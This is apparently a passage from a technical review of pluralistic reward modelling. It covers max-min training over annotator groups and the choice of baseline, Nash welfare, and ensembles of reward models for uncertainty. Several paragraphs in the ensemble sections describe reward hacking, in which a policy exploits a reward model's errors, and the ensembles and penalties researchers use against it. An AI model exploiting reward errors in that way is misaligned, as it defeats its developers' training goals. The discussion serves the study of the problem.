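Every adjustment removes the effect of the added constant, but the adjustments still give different results because each defines "worst off" differently. Subtracting each group's lowest reward picks out the group closest to its worst possible response, so the result can depend on a response that nobody would choose. If a third response had rewards of 0 for group 1 and −3 for group 2, group 2 would appear to be doing well with either P or Q, and the policy would shift towards P.

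Subtracting each group's average reward under the starting model picks out the group that has gained least from training. The starting model gives every group a gain of zero, so the max-min policy can't leave any group with a lower average than it started with, at least according to the learned rewards. But when two groups want opposite things, as P and Q do, any change hurts one of them, so the policy stays where it was. As with dominance, whoever benefits from the starting point keeps that benefit.

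Subtracting each group's own best value from the value it gets identifies the group that has given up most. A model trained this way chooses P 60% of the time because group 1 has more at stake, with a reward gap of 1.1 against 0.3 for the other group. Each group ends up 0.06 below its own best value. The claim that group 1 has more at stake assumes that the sizes of the fitted reward gaps are meaningful.

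Dividing by the standard deviation avoids relying on those sizes, but it treats all groups as if they cared equally, so a group that barely distinguishes P from Q has as much influence as one that finds P offensive.

The choice of baseline also matters for methods that skip the reward model. Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) trains a policy directly on labels to lower the largest loss of any group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that this doesn't control how far each group's loss is above its own lowest achievable loss. If the members of one group choose A only 60% of the time, no model can bring their loss below 0.67. A second group that chooses A 90% of the time could reach 0.33, but training concentrates on the first group's noisier labels unless the second group's loss rises above 0.67, which is close to the 0.69 of a coin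 toss.

### When the worst-off group is also small

Max-min training treats small and large groups alike, but a small group's reward model is trained on fewer labels. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Under max-min training, smaller minorities scored lower, and the minority's score came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the population.

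They remedy this by fitting the groups' rewards jointly. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of shared functions, as each person's reward is in LoRe. Everyone's labels help train the shared functions, and max-min training then proceeds as before.

Mukherjee and colleagues support the method with a lemma about which group is worst off. Each group has a policy that would be best for that group alone. According to the lemma, the worst-off group is the one whose policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most evenly over responses. This is plausible because a group with weak or noisy preferences has small reward gaps and never gets a very high reward.

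The lemma is false as stated. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its best policy, so it can't change the entropy, but it can change which group is worst off. In the P and Q example, adding 2 to group 2's rewards makes group 1 the worst off, even though group 2 still has the higher entropy. The proof drops a term that differs between groups, which is valid only if a fixed baseline has already made that term equal across them.

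Adding a baseline isn't enough to fix the lemma, because the proof later replaces a cross-entropy with an entropy. Suppose the 80/20 example has a third group that is indifferent between A and B, alongside the two opposed groups. If each group's baseline is its own best value, the max-min policy produces A half the time. The opposed groups each lose 0.51 and the indifferent group loses nothing, although its entropy is the highest of the three. Mukherjee and colleagues use the lemma to calculate how many labels max-min training needs, so that calculation is also in doubt.

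Their argument for sharing has a similar problem. With separate reward models, the bound on a group's error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from that group. With shared functions, the stated bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from all groups combined. If a minority supplied 100 of 10,000 labels, sharing would make its bound about ten times smaller. But the same bound would apply to a group that supplied no labels, even though nothing could determine that group's weights. The proof adds up each group's errors on its own pairs, then treats the total as if one group had judged all the pairs.

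Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a more believable bound for a closely related model. Let n be the number of labels from each group, d the size of the embedding, r the number of shared functions and M the number of groups. Separate fitting gives an error of roughly √(d / n). Sharing replaces d with about

r² + d · r² · ln d / M.

The error still falls only as the group's own labels increase, but the group needs fewer of them when many groups share the functions. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers and two shared functions, this expression is about 140 for a thousand groups, far below 4,096. For two groups it is about 68,000, so the bound guarantees no benefit from sharing.

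Mukherjee and colleagues tested two groups, with at least two shared functions. On a given embedding, two shared functions can represent any pair of separate reward heads, so the best possible fit to the labels is the same whether or not the groups share functions. Any benefit has to come from how training approaches that fit, such as one group's head starting from features that the other group's labels have shaped.

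They ran three experiments with simulated groups:

- **Film reviews** (GPT-2): the majority wants short reviews, and the minority wants positive ones that are also fairly short.
- **Mathematics** (a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems): both groups want correct answers, but the majority mainly wants brief ones and the minority mainly wants long, step-by-step explanations.
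- **Dialogue** (a 1.1-billion-parameter Llama model): the majority mainly wants harmless answers, and the minority wants only helpfulness.

The paper focuses on the minority's average score. The table instead shows the lower of the two groups' scores, because max-min training is designed to raise that score. The table's last column shows results from max-min training on the true scoring rules instead of learned rewards.

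| Experiment | Minority share | Separate reward models | Shared functions | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.445 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 5% | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 10% | 0.592 | 0.706 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.523 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.415 |
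| Mathematics | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |
| Dialogue | 1% | −0.119 | −0.329 | 0.032 |
| Dialogue | 10% | −0.221 | −0.244 | 0.032 |

Sharing helped in seven of the eleven settings. On film reviews, it raised the minority's score from 0.590 to 0.687 when the minority's share was 1%, and from 0.673 to 0.725 when it was 20%. With separate reward models, though, the majority scored lower than the minority in all four film-review runs, so a small sample can't fully explain the poor results.

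Sharing does worse on mathematics once the minority reaches 15%. This fits the theory, since a group with enough labels of its own needs other people's labels less. Sharing also does worse in both dialogue settings, where the majority is the worst-off group and sharing lowers its score further.

The mathematics results look noisy. With separate reward models, the minority's score falls from 0.239 to 0.137 as its share rises from 1% to 5%, then recovers. With shared functions, the score drifts down as the minority supplies more labels, although more labels should raise it. The paper's error margins for these scores are at most 0.004, far smaller than these changes, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs. Several runs per setting would show how much of the variation in the table is due to chance.

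### Average, Nash welfare and minimum

Max-min is one end of a family of rules. Zhong and colleagues score a policy that gives M groups average rewards of v₁ to v_M by

W = ( (v₁^α + … + v_M^α) / M )^(1/α), with α at most 1.

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average. As α approaches 0, W becomes the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, which ranks policies by the product of the groups' rewards. As α goes to minus infinity, W becomes the minimum. For P, with rewards of 2 and 0.5, W is 1.25 at α = 1, 1.00 at α = 0 and 0.80 at α = −1. For Q, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, W is near 0.85 at all three values. Q scores higher than P once α falls below about −0.7. By choosing α, a developer can give the worse-off group extra weight without going all the way to the minimum.

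Averaging has the strongest backing from theory. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that widely accepted axioms lead to adding up people's utilities. Averaging is also practical because adding a constant to one group's rewards changes every policy's average equally. The unknown constants therefore don't affect how policies rank, although the units of each group's rewards still can.

Under Nash welfare, by contrast, multiplying one group's rewards by 4 doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every policy's product of group rewards by 4. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change the ranking. The table shows which response each rule picks after different changes to group 2's rewards.

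| Change to group 2's rewards | Average | Nash welfare | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | P | Q |
| Multiply by 4 | Q | P | P |
| Add 2 | P | P | P |
| Subtract 0.4 | P | Q | Q |

Nash welfare also requires every reward to be positive. Zhong and colleagues ensure this by adding the same constant to all the rewards, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy, even though the constant cancels out whenever two rewards are compared. Bargaining theory traditionally solves this by counting only each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement. With P and Q, if the groups would get the starting model without an agreement, no policy gives both of them a gain, so the rule has nothing to maximise.

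*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares the three rules for allocating scarce devices, such as blood-sugar monitors, to groups of patients, where outcomes have real units. In one example, there are two units to share. A group that receives b units reaches an outcome of 2b + 1 if it is group 1 and 4(b + 1) if it is group 2. Maximising the total gives both units to group 2, for outcomes of 1 and 12. Max-min gives both to group 1, for outcomes of 5 and 4. Nash welfare, which maximises the product of the outcomes, gives each group one unit, for outcomes of 3 and 8. The product is then 24, compared with 12 and 20 under the other two rules, and the total is 11, between their totals of 13 and 9.

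Nash welfare and max-min can also find a compromise that a pooled reward model misses. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population gives three options rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The population splits evenly on every pair, so a pooled reward model gives all three options the same score. Nash welfare and max-min both select the middle option, which gives everyone 0.5.

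This works only because Zhong and colleagues restrict the policy to one fixed response per prompt. A coin toss between the two extremes also gives both groups an average of 0.5, so if the middle option were worth 0.45, both rules would prefer the coin toss. A developer who values compromise for its own sake therefore has to apply the rule to each response instead of to averages.

The rules also differ in how much they depend on how the developer divides people into groups. If a developer splits one group into two identical halves, the minimum stays the same, but an average or product that counts every group equally gives those people twice the influence. Weighting groups by their number of members solves this for the average, but Zhong and colleagues treat equal weights as a moral choice that has to come from outside the mathematics.

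Averaging no longer saves as much computation as it once did. Xiong and Singh break the search for the best policy under any rule in the family into a series of weighted-average problems. If a developer has already trained a policy for each objective, they can solve these problems approximately by combining those policies.

### Extreme and badly measured groups

The main objection to max-min is that one group can determine the outcome for everyone. Killian and colleagues describe a group that hardly benefits from anything it receives. Suppose each unit adds 0.001 to this group's outcome and 1,000 to another group's, and each group starts with one unit. If there are two more units to share, max-min gives both to the first group, raising its outcome from 0.001 to 0.003. The other group stays at 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. The result is very inefficient and still extremely unequal.

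The equivalent for a language model would be a group that dislikes nearly everything the model can write. That group's average reward stays the lowest whatever the policy does, so every update aims to make the group slightly less unhappy, and the other groups' preferences have no influence.

Estimation errors can have the same effect. Suppose ten groups all have a true average reward of 1, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 0.7. The algorithm then trains for a group that only looks worse off than the others. This will happen most often to small groups, because their estimates have the largest errors.

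A group might also distort the result deliberately. In the 80/20 example, with each group's own best value as the baseline, the max-min policy produces A half the time. If the minority's annotators chose B 99% of the time instead of 90%, their apparent loss from any compromise would grow, and the policy would produce A only 34% of the time. Annotators who were just more careful would cause the same shift. Zhong and colleagues note that later work found methods like theirs open to strategic labelling. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a learner that limits manipulation, but doesn't rule it out, by relying on a median of fitted estimates.

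An egalitarian would reply that a rule for protecting the worst-off group ought to let that group steer the result. On this view, the group needs protection because it is small, since averaging lets many small benefits outweigh a severe harm to a few people. In Shirali and colleagues' example, averaging rejects the response that offends one person in ten. If the response offended only one person in a hundred, its average would be 0.89, against 0.5 for the alternative, and averaging would accept it. Max-min would reject it in both cases.

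An egalitarian can also accept part of the objection about hopeless groups by adopting lexicographic max-min, a common refinement that first raises the lowest group as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The other groups then still have a say when nothing can help the worst-off group. The refinement doesn't change the result in the example from Killian and colleagues, where the worst-off group gains a tiny amount from each unit. A developer who finds that result unacceptable has to give up strict priority for the worst off, perhaps by using Nash welfare, which would give each group one unit.

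The reply is convincing where there is independent evidence about who is worst off, as with patients' blood sugar. It is much weaker for rewards learned from preference pairs, where a group may count as worst off only because of an arbitrary constant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits max-min training and similar methods with making the aggregation rule more explicit, though it does not regard all of them as settled practice. The baseline needs to be just as explicit. A developer can ask each group how acceptable it finds a few fixed responses, which gives the rewards a common reference point that comparisons lack. Alternatively, the developer can repeat the training with several baselines and check whether the same group comes out lowest each time.

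## Comparing the set with an ensemble of interchangeable reward models

Before Chakraborty and colleagues took the minimum over groups of annotators, other researchers were already taking it over ensembles of interchangeable reward models, which all have the same target, to guard against the models' mistakes. Both kinds of set give several scores to every response, but their disagreements have different causes and should be handled differently.

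### Building an anonymous ensemble

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used a typical recipe. For each member, they did the following:

1. Copy a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a single number.
2. Give every preference pair a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that each member trains on a different half of the data, counted twice.
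3. Fine-tune the whole network on the weighted labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

Cheaper versions share one network and train only a small head or a LoRA adapter for each member.

Developers use the spread of scores across an ensemble's members to estimate where a reward model is likely to be wrong, which can help them choose the next pairs to label. They also use ensembles, alongside the KL penalty, to stop reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes. If each member makes different mistakes, a response that exploits one member's mistakes gets ordinary scores from the others.

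*UMM-RM* (2025) reports that in 2023 Coste and colleagues studied three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for the members' variance. Eisenstein and colleagues found that same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because every member shares some errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later proved why averaging helps. If a reward model is close to the true reward on the starting model's responses, the improvement from training on it carries over to the true reward. Averaging several training runs brings the reward model closer, but it can only remove errors that vary from run to run.

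### How far identical models differ

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared the models' scores on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. The scores run from 1 to 20, and the table shows median variances across the ten models.

| Type of prompt | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the gap between the two responses |
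|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large for ten models that are meant to be identical. Most of it is harmless because labels don't fix a reward's absolute level, so each training run settles on a different one. If the scores for two responses varied independently, the variance of the gap between them would be about twice that of a single score. In the table, it is about 3 to 400 times smaller.

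A developer who measures uncertainty by the spread of raw scores therefore mostly measures these arbitrary levels. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, addresses this with a training penalty that pulls each member's scores towards zero. The developer can also compare score gaps instead of raw scores.

### When disagreement reveals error

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's members disagree most where they are most wrong. Real labels don't reveal the true preference probabilities, so they trained one reward model on a large set of summary comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth and drew new labels from them. The rank correlation between the members' variance and their error was about 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members, which explains only 13% of the variation in error.

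In a separate test on real labels, using the ensemble to choose which 4,096 pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained network. The starting network also mattered in *RewardUQ*, where ensembles of small heads did much better on a network already trained as a reward model than on a general-purpose one. No method of estimating uncertainty was consistently best.

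Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give formulas that show the limits of disagreement as a warning. Suppose there are J members whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average score's error = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ),

expected disagreement between members = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With four members, a σ² of 1 and a ρ of 0.5, the ensemble's error variance is 0.625 and the disagreement among its members is 0.375. If ρ rises to 0.9, the disagreement drops to 0.075 but the error variance rises to 0.925.

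No calculation on the scores alone can detect the part of the error that all members share. If every member overrates flattering responses by the same amount, the scores are the same as if those responses really were that much better.

When Afrin and Shihab tested public reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 models with independent errors. That figure is probably too low, because they measured error against another reward model, whose own mistakes appear as errors shared by all four.

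### The two kinds of set compared

| | Anonymous ensemble | Plural set |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the differences | Random starting weights and resampled labels | Different people's labels or different named values |
| Effect of more labels | Members converge | Each member settles on its own target |
| Swapping two members | Changes nothing | Gives people somebody else's reward function |
| Removing a member | Makes the estimate slightly noisier | Leaves a group or value unrepresented |
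| Reasonable reaction to disagreement | Collect more labels or limit how far the policy moves | Serve people separately or choose a rule for settling the conflict |

In the 80/20 example, if each ensemble member is fitted to its own resample of the pooled labels for that one pair, the members' reward gaps centre on 1.05. Their standard deviation is about 0.23 with 100 labels and 0.02 with 10,000. Group reward models fitted to the same labels approach +2.2 and −2.2. With plenty of data, the members of the anonymous ensemble have almost the same reward gap for a pair that splits the population, so their agreement is no evidence that people agree.

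The usual terms for uncertainty can obscure this. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) explain in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that a popular formula splits the entropy of a set's average prediction into two parts. Researchers call the average entropy of the members' own predictions aleatoric, or irreducible. The rest comes from differences between members, and is called epistemic, or reducible.

For the two groups in the 80/20 example, the formula gives 0.573 = 0.325 + 0.248. In an anonymous ensemble, the 0.248 would be uncertainty that more labels could remove. Here it is the amount by which knowing an annotator's group would lower the loss, and more labels won't reduce it.

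A developer can check how much of the difference between group reward models is due to chance by dividing the annotators at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones and training a reward model for each. The random groups' models form an interchangeable ensemble. If the real groups' models differ from each other no more than these do, there is little reason to attribute the differences to the groups.

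### Two meanings of the minimum

In the earlier example, response P has rewards of 2 and 0.5, and response Q has rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. Ranking by the minimum reward puts Q first whether the two rewards come from two training runs or from two groups.

If the scores come from two training runs, P has one true reward, and the best guess is 1.25, compared with 0.85 for Q. Choosing Q lowers the expected reward by 0.4 but avoids the risk that P is really worth only 0.5. More labels would help determine P's true reward, and the developer might then switch to P.

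If the numbers come from two groups, both can be correct. Choosing Q lowers group 1's reward by 1.1 and raises group 2's by 0.3, and more labels won't remove that trade-off. Whether to accept it is a question about fairness, and answering that question depends on the two groups' rewards being comparable.

Taking the minimum over an ensemble becomes more cautious as members are added. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the minimum falls below the true reward by 0.56s on average with two members, 1.16s with five and 1.54s with ten. The size of an ensemble is therefore a setting to tune, whereas adding a group to a plural set gives more people a claim to protection.

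*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a minimum over reward functions as a precaution. Because the learned reward is only a proxy for the true one, it trains a policy to do well under an adversarial reward function, which need not describe anyone's preferences.

There isn't much evidence that taking the minimum score is the best way to be cautious. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems and used five public reward models to pick one answer per problem. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 13 for the minimum and 9 for the best single reward model. Neither difference from the mean was statistically reliable.

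Penalising the variance barely reduced the risk of a worse policy in tests by Banerjee and colleagues, who used a twenty-member ensemble to train two policies. They measured this risk as the chance that the trained policy was worse than its starting model, according to a separate reward model trained on human labels. With the loosest limit on how far the policy could move, the larger policy's risk was 64% with ordinary training, 62% with the penalty and 5% with their own method, which centres each reward and divides it by its variance so that uncertain scores affect the policy less. For the smaller policy, the figures were 38%, 37% and 25%.

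If a developer applies a variance penalty to groups, it can select a response that every group likes less. Suppose the score is the mean group reward minus the variance. A response with group rewards of 5 and 1 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so it scores −1. A response with rewards of 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.9 and wins, although both groups prefer the first. Scoring responses by their minimum group reward at least never produces this result.

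Some methods treat human disagreement as a kind of model error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the variance of an ensemble and the variance of annotators' ratings, and lowers the confidence assigned to an action when either is high. In one experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), a language model gives each response a range of scores, which is wider if people are likely to disagree about the response. Training then keeps the policy closer to the starting model where the range is wide.

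This makes sense if contested responses are dangerous. Otherwise, it keeps the starting model's behaviour on the questions where people differ, which favours those who were happy with that behaviour.

### An ensemble inside each group

A developer can combine both kinds of set by training several reward models for each group. The total variance of the models' reward gaps then splits into variance within groups and variance between groups. In this table, two groups have three reward models each, and both pairs of responses produce the same six gaps.

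| | Group 1's models | Group 2's models | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second pair | 1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, −1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

On the first pair, the groups want different things, and the developer has to decide how to settle the disagreement. On the second, the developer doesn't yet know what either group wants and should collect more labels. If the six gaps were listed without their groups, the two pairs would look the same.

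The developer should average the models within each group before comparing groups. Taking one minimum over all six models mixes caution about estimation error with fairness between groups, and worsens max-min's existing bias towards groups with noisy estimates. Subtracting a safety margin from each group's average has a similar effect. If two groups both have a true reward of 1, but the small group's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the large group's has 0.1, subtracting one standard deviation gives the small group 0.7 and the large group 0.9. Max-min training would then favour the small group because it supplied fewer labels. A developer might want this extra protection for small groups, but should choose it deliberately.

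To measure uncertainty about a group, the developer should resample whole annotators instead of single labels. Suppose a group has ten annotators with 100 labels each, and their individual chances of preferring a certain kind of response vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Resampling labels gives a standard error of about 0.016 for the group's average. Resampling annotators gives about 0.065, which is more realistic because another ten people could have had different preferences.

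The number of models is the number of groups times the number of members, so sharing most of the network matters even more here. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters worked better against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

### Can random seeds stand in for people?

Most datasets don't record who gave each label, so an anonymous ensemble that could reproduce human disagreement would be convenient. In *SeedBERT*, Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023) propose such an ensemble for recognising emotions. They asked five people to name the main emotion in each of 500 clips from film reviews and found that people often chose differently because they focused on different parts of the sentence. They reasoned that language models with different random last layers might also focus on different parts.

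Sampath and colleagues trained several copies of the language model BERT on a single label per clip and combined their predictions by voting. This was 30.8% accurate, compared with 20.4% for one copy. Two methods that had access to the individual ratings scored lower than the vote, at 28.4% and 18.0%.

Voting often improves accuracy even when people agree, so an accuracy gain from voting isn't evidence that the copies resemble annotators. The direct comparison between the copies' votes and the annotators' choices is an example chart for one clip. A clip that all five people called happy and a clip that only three called happy can also carry the same training label, so the copies can learn about the disagreement only indirectly, from similar clips with different labels.

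An ensemble can pick up some indirect information about human disagreement even when each training example has only one label. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) trained an ensemble on photographs of faces with one label each, then compared its uncertainty with how much people had disagreed about each face. The differences between members had a rank correlation of 0.586 with human disagreement. The correlation was higher for the average of the members' individual uncertainties, at 0.657, and for a model trained on the full distribution of people's votes, at 0.671.

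An ensemble can therefore help find the faces that people disagree about, but it can't show which people see anger and which see fear, or whether the people who disagree about one face also disagree about another.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, modelled individual annotators. In their main dataset, 18 annotators had labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. They tried a separate BERT for each annotator, and also designs that used mostly the same network for all annotators.

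For each post, the study compared the variance of the 18 predicted labels with the variance of the real ones. In all the designs, the variance of the predicted labels tracked human disagreement better than two standard measures of a single model's uncertainty: its confidence in its answer, and the variance of its predictions when parts of the network are switched off at random. On Reddit comments labelled for six emotions, the shared network's variance also tracked disagreement better than both measures, except for joy on the full dataset.

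The shared network with a separate head for each annotator was the most practical design. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for predicting the majority's label on the Gab posts.

| Design | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| Separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared network, one head per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

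This is good evidence for modelling individual annotators, but not for preferring that to an ensemble whose members differ only in random seed, because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues didn't test such an ensemble. A fair test would compare the 18 annotators' heads with 18 heads trained on everyone's labels from different random starts.

They also trained one model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well as the shared networks, with a correlation of 0.47. The separate heads are useful for predicting who will object, but a developer who only wants to flag contested posts doesn't need a model of each annotator.

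### Members without names

The set of reward functions that Halpern and colleagues propose falls between the two kinds. It represents disagreement between people, but no member belongs to a particular person or group. For each pair of responses, let p be the share of annotators who prefer A and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward functions that score A higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

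average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε is enough, however many annotators there are. A simple version of the argument is to draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally. The variance of p̂ is then p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), and at least one draw must do as well as the average. Eight functions can therefore bring the typical error down to 18 percentage points, and 25 can bring it down to 10.

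The argument proves that a small set exists but doesn't show how to find one, because nobody observes the annotators' reward functions. Even with a single prompt and exact vote shares for every pair, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Halpern and colleagues instead train one reward function on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, and then readjust all the weights. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B and the first function ranks A above B. The remaining error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which pushes the second function to rank B above A. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would match the annotators on this pair, but the same weights also have to work for every other pair.

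The experiments tested sets of up to eight functions on four datasets. The majority share in the table is the average share of annotators who chose the more popular response.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Annotators per pair | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit summaries | People | 7.6 | 84% |

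On all four, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function, which always picks the majority's preferred response. The gains tapered off at around six functions. The functions also ranked new responses differently, though less so for the Reddit summaries.

The majority rule is a weak baseline on divided data. A reward function paired with its exact reverse, at equal weights, splits every vote 50/50 and contains no information about anyone's preferences. Yet its average squared error is lower than the majority rule's by 0.75 minus the majority share. Its error would be lower by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, but higher by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit, so the Reddit result is the most convincing of the four. A pooled reward model could also predict a 63/37 split through its Bradley–Terry probability. It fails this test only because pairwise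 calibration counts votes and gives a single function only one vote.

Sampling error raises a set's measured error. If the true share is 63% and four people label the pair, the observed share has a variance of 0.058, so even a perfect set would appear to have an error of 0.058. Halpern and colleagues prove that this extra error is the same for every set, so a developer can still compare sets fairly.

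Their theorem about outliers is also weakest where people disagree most. For any β of at least 2, a reward function is an outlier if its rate of disagreement with random annotators exceeds the sum of β times the lowest achievable rate and (β + 1)√ε, so the threshold rises as people disagree more. Outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and removing them leaves a calibration error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

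On MultiPref, every function disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time. Since disagreement can't exceed 100%, no function counts as an outlier once β passes 2.7. At β = 2.7, the theorem still allows outliers to hold up to 59% of the weight. The same calculation for the Reddit summaries gives a limit of 19%.

Pairwise calibration also assumes that every annotator has a firm preference. If everyone labelled at random, a calibrated set would still have to put half its weight on each side of every pair, and its members would represent preferences that no annotator holds. The developer can't check for this by swapping members between annotators, because members aren't assigned to particular annotators.

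### A spread without members

Distributional reward models, a baseline in the tests of VPL, drop the members altogether. One version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each response's reward a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, so that

P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 0.76.

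*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by 10 leaves this probability unchanged, so preference pairs can't determine the size of the spread. The paper proves that two extra yes-or-no labels per response can determine it, if one records whether the response passes a lower fixed threshold and the other whether it passes a higher one.

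Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2.

The method beat other reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a fourth dataset with divided labels. However, its threshold labels came from taking a single score from another reward model or an AI judge and cutting it at two points. In the theorem, threshold labels reflect the same spread of opinion that the model is trying to learn. A single score fixes the scale but contains no information about how people differ over that response.

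Even a correctly measured spread doesn't capture how users' opinions of different responses are correlated. Suppose half of users like jokes and half don't. A plain answer has a reward of 0 for everyone, while two joking answers have rewards of 3 and 2 for the first half and −2 and −3 for the second. Every user prefers the first joke to the second with probability 0.73. A model with the correct means and standard deviations predicts 0.61, because it treats the two rewards as independent. A developer can use it to see that both jokes are divisive, but it has no reward function for the users who want the plain answer.
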